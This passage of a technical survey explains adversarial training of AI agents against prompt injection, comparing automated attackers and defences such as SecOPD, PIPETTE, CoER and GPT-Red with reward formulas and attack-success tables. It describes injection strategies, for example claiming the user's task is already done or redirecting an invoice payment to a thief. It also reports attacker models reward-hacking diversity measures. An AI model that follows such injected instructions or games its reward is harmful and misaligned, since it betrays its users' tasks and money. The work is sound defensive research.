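Filters, monitors and restrictions leave the agent's model as it was. A developer who controls the weights can instead retrain the model on attacks that have worked against it, so that similar ones are less likely to steer it. This is adversarial training. For the invoice assistant, it could go as follows:

1. The developer builds a sandbox, which is a simulated office with invoices, a payment tool and a list of user requests. Each request comes with an attacker's goal, such as a payment to a stranger.
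2. An automated attacker writes injections, and the assistant does its task with each of them in place.
3. Code checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's goal, and the developer keeps every injection that worked.
4. The developer trains the assistant on tasks that contain these injections, mixed with clean tasks.

He and colleagues write the usual reward for an attacked run as

r = U × (1 − A)

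Here U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's goal, and each is 0 otherwise.

The assistant can't just learn to refuse, as a model facing a jailbreak can. If it stops work at a suspicious invoice, it scores 0, the same as if it had paid the thief, although the two mistakes need different corrections. The score also doesn't show which step went wrong. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward: 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for completing neither the user's task nor the attacker's, as when the agent stops early, and −1 for carrying out the attacker's goal.

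### Training on ready-made attacks

The first training defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, used injections that researchers had written by hand or built from templates, rather than an automated attacker. StruQ trains the model to answer a contaminated input with a good response to the clean version. SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train the model to prefer a response that follows the user over one that follows the injection.

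*SecOPD* points out that a model often does both tasks in a single response, which then fits neither label. Its method scores every token instead. The model in training writes a response to the contaminated input, and a frozen copy of the original model rates the same tokens as if it had received the clean input. The feedback for token zₜ is

Aₜ = log p(zₜ | clean input) − log p(zₜ | contaminated input)

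where the first probability comes from the frozen copy and the second from the model in training. Both also depend on the tokens written so far. Suppose the model in training gives the thief's account number a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy, which has never seen that number, gives it 0.001. The feedback is then log(0.001/0.5) ≈ −6.2, so training makes the number much less likely. Tokens that belong to the user's task get feedback near zero and stay roughly as they were.

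*SecOPD* tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, using text tasks without tools. The attacker was PISmith, Yin and colleagues' trained attack model, and a case counted as broken if any of ten injections worked. PISmith broke 97.9% of cases with no defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. It broke 61.2% with a version of SecOPD that gave each response a single score. Nasr and colleagues had also found that adaptive attacks nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign.

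SecOPD's training injections were mostly simple, placed at the start or end of the outside text. Better feedback can therefore make a large difference even without an adaptive attacker during training.

### A stronger attacker and a weaker defender

He et al. used PISmith and RL-Hammer to test whether an attacker that breaks more tasks provides better training material. Both methods train an attacking model with GRPO, as AutoInject does, and need a way to learn when successes are rare.

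RL-Hammer trains against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time, so that some attempts succeed from the start. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced it, reports attack success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5.

Yin and colleagues found that when successes are rare, ordinary GRPO copies the few injections that worked. The attacker's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, then collapses and it stops exploring. PISmith adds a bonus for variety whenever entropy falls below a set level. It also multiplies the credit for each success by

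1 + (γ − 1) × (τ − r̄)/τ

as long as r̄, the average success rate, is below a threshold τ. With the maximum multiplier γ set to 5, a success counts three times as much when r̄ is half of τ, and the usual amount once r̄ reaches τ.

He and colleagues ran both attackers against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the agent on each collection of injections, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo task pairs with three attacks absent from both collections: a fixed attack, TAP, and the evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's injections had an attack success rate of 47.5%, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's had 27.5%.

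The table shows this worst-case ASR for two models and two training methods. In supervised training, the agent copies recorded actions from clean runs, while in reinforcement learning it chooses its own actions and receives a reward. The last column gives the results for PIPETTE's own attacker, which He and colleagues built in response to the puzzle.

| Agent's model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
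|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Zorz (2026) notes in a news report on the study, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, that the main gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. In the other three rows, PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, and one of those differences favours PISmith. The evidence that a more successful attacker produces a weaker defender therefore comes almost entirely from one row. Across all four rows, PISmith's larger collection brought no consistent benefit.

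The training method mattered at least as much. When trained on PISmith's injections, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case ASR of 47.5% with reinforcement learning and 12.5% with supervised training, but supervised training also lowered the share of clean tasks it completed from 60.8% to 53.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training on the same injections reduced completed tasks from 40.2% to 16.5%, so supervised training may make agents appear safer partly because they do less.

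### One strategy in many wordings

He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing the same strategies. An attacker rewarded for every success has no incentive to abandon a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. It can use that strategy on hundreds of tasks, and an agent trained on those attacks learns to resist that strategy and little else.

Both attackers include measures to keep their injections varied, but these measures compare the injections' wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* reports that attacking models tend to "reward-hack" such measures, for example by changing capitalization while keeping the same strategy. PISmith's bonus for variety also shrinks as successes become common, which may be just when the attacker has converged on one strategy.

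To examine strategy rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced these descriptions to 32 recurring strategies. A second model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained injections from an unrelated attack. If an attacker kept finding new strategies, this score should have risen as its collection of injections grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell.

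This supports the diagnosis but does not prove it. He and colleagues did not check the grading model against human judgements, and they measured coverage of only one unseen attack. Both attackers also ran out of new strategies. Repetition is therefore a better explanation for why neither attacker produced a strong defender than for why PISmith's defender was the weaker of the two.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI independently saw the same repetition. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so they trained it against many different defenders. In a trial with nine defenders, injections that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weakness.

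### Rewarding new strategies and judging each token

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for strategies it has not used before:

r_new = A × (1 − E)

A is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed, and E is the share of the injection that known strategies explain. If known strategies explain 90% of a working injection, the reward is 0.1. If they explain 20%, the reward is 0.8. A failed injection gets no reward, however unusual it is, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense. PIPETTE updates its list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so returning to an earlier strategy brings almost no reward.

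This attacker broke more tasks than PISmith (70.5% on Qwen3-4B), and agents trained on its injections had the lowest worst-case ASR in all four rows of the table. It also collected the most injections, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

PIPETTE then trains the agent in two stages. The agent first learns to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest observation contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It then practises on attacked and clean tasks and earns rewards for completing them safely and for making these checks.

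During this practice, PIPETTE also scores each token y that the agent writes after it has read an injection. The developer planted the injection, so the software can point it out to the model and compare two probabilities:

r(y) = log [ p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to follow it) ]

If the real supplier's account number has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.1 under the second, its score is log 6 ≈ 1.8, and training makes the number more likely. The thief's account number gets a negative score. In SecOPD, the rating model never receives the injection, whereas PIPETTE rates tokens with the injection present so that the agent can learn to recognise it and still use the text around it.

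He and colleagues tested the parts of this training on Qwen3-4B, using a fixed attack and 97 clean tasks.

| Version of the agent | ASR | Utility under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.2% | 31.9% | 60 of 97 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 58 of 97 |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 59 of 97 |
| With the two checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 63 of 97 |

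Most of the resistance came from ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's injections. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack. With token scores, the agent completed four more clean tasks, but that is a small gain to infer from one training run.

### How strong was the test?

The main results cover three models, the same 40 AgentDojo task pairs, and two iterative-adaptive searches with up to about 250 attempts per pair.

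| Model | Training | ASR under TAP | ASR under evolutionary search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
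| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

Across the three models, PIPETTE's ASR ranges from 0% to 10%, and the agents complete almost as many clean tasks as before, or slightly more. But utility under attack fell on Qwen3.6-27B, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%. The results on Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B are the most informative because the same searches often succeeded against the original models. Llama-3.1-8B was hard to hijack from the start, perhaps because it often fails at tasks in general.

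Fixed attacks would not have shown these differences. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE both had an average attack success rate of about 0.5% across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo.

The 0% to 10% range is limited evidence for several reasons. With only 40 pairs, a model with a true failure rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of producing TAP's score of zero. He and colleagues kept the test small because running both searches on all 420 of their AgentDojo pairs could take 209,160 runs per table row. They chose pairs that fixed attacks had already broken on Qwen3-4B, so the results measure known weak spots rather than average performance on ordinary tasks. They did not report results for the same searches against the fully trained Qwen3-4B, where the puzzle was clearest.

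The attacking model was also small, with four billion parameters, and TAP depends heavily on the model that writes its attacks. The Meta-SecAlign results suggest that the choice of attack could matter a lot. The two searches by He and colleagues succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases against the Llama-3.1-8B version. Chen and colleagues reached 21.9% against a 70-billion-parameter version with AutoInject, and PISmith reached 94.0% against the Qwen version. The models and tasks differ, but a low ASR under He and colleagues' searches does not rule out a high one under another attack.

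He et al. assume that an attacker may know how the defence works, but neither search used that knowledge. Each ran with its public instructions and adapted only to what the agent did. Knowing how the defence worked had helped the attacker in Nasr et al. against MELON. PIPETTE has not faced a comparable test, and no outside group appears to have attacked the trained models yet.

Training and testing were also not fully separate. No AgentDojo task appeared in training, but AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of their attackers' goals are similar.

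### Training the attacker and the agent together

PIPETTE's attacker faces only the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that the training creates. PIPETTE leaves repeated rounds of attack and training to future work, and warns that an attacker starting afresh against the hardened agent may succeed too rarely to learn anything.

CoER trains the attacker and the agent together. The attacker can inject text at several points in one task and adjust later injections to what the agent has done so far. Each also trains against older versions of the other, so that the agent stays resistant to earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way and tested it on 1,187 attacked cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

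| Training | ASR | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint training, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training, with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Joint training, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

After joint training alone, the attacker still succeeded in a quarter of cases. The largest drop came from the last stage, in which the agent learned to copy runs where two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had completed a task safely under attack. Joint training contributed to this stage by supplying its starting point and the attackers that the stronger models faced. The final 0.2% success rate is not comparable with PIPETTE's results, because CoER's test attacker had fixed weights and one attempt at each injection point, whereas PIPETTE's agents faced about 250 attempts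 at every task.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a publicly available browser agent on adaptive attacks. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning tries each injection in a simulator, reads the agent's actions and private reasoning, and revises the text before submitting it. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks it failed to resist and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post does not report how often attacks worked before and after. It compares prompt injection to online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

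OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, trained alongside many defending models, with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent flagship models. It is allowed to edit one tool result or a few ordinary files, and it can query the target repeatedly before choosing a final attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), its attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios modelled on the public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real one. This is direct evidence that an attack developed on a private copy can work on a live agent.

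OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. The results vary greatly with the test:

- Against direct injections, which arrive through the chat and not the environment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 0.05% of cases.
- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition-style scenarios, under 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- On attacks, datasets and types of task kept out of training, including GPT-Red's most effective injections, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

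The last result is the most useful for judging robustness to new attacks. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Most of these tests use GPT-Red, the attacker that supplied the training data, and outsiders cannot repeat them because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. OpenAI reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected, which makes it less likely that the gains came from refusing more requests.

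Training an agent against changes to one tool result may not prepare it for changes to its whole environment. GPT-5.5 still leaked private data in most of OpenART's cases, even though OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train it. However, OpenART's attacker had far more access. Mou and colleagues generate entire training environments automatically, which could give agents more varied practice.

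Almost all of this training teaches agents to ignore injected instructions, so it may do little to protect them from false information. A fake invoice that contains no commands could pass both of PIPETTE's checks, because paying it appears to serve the bookkeeper's request.
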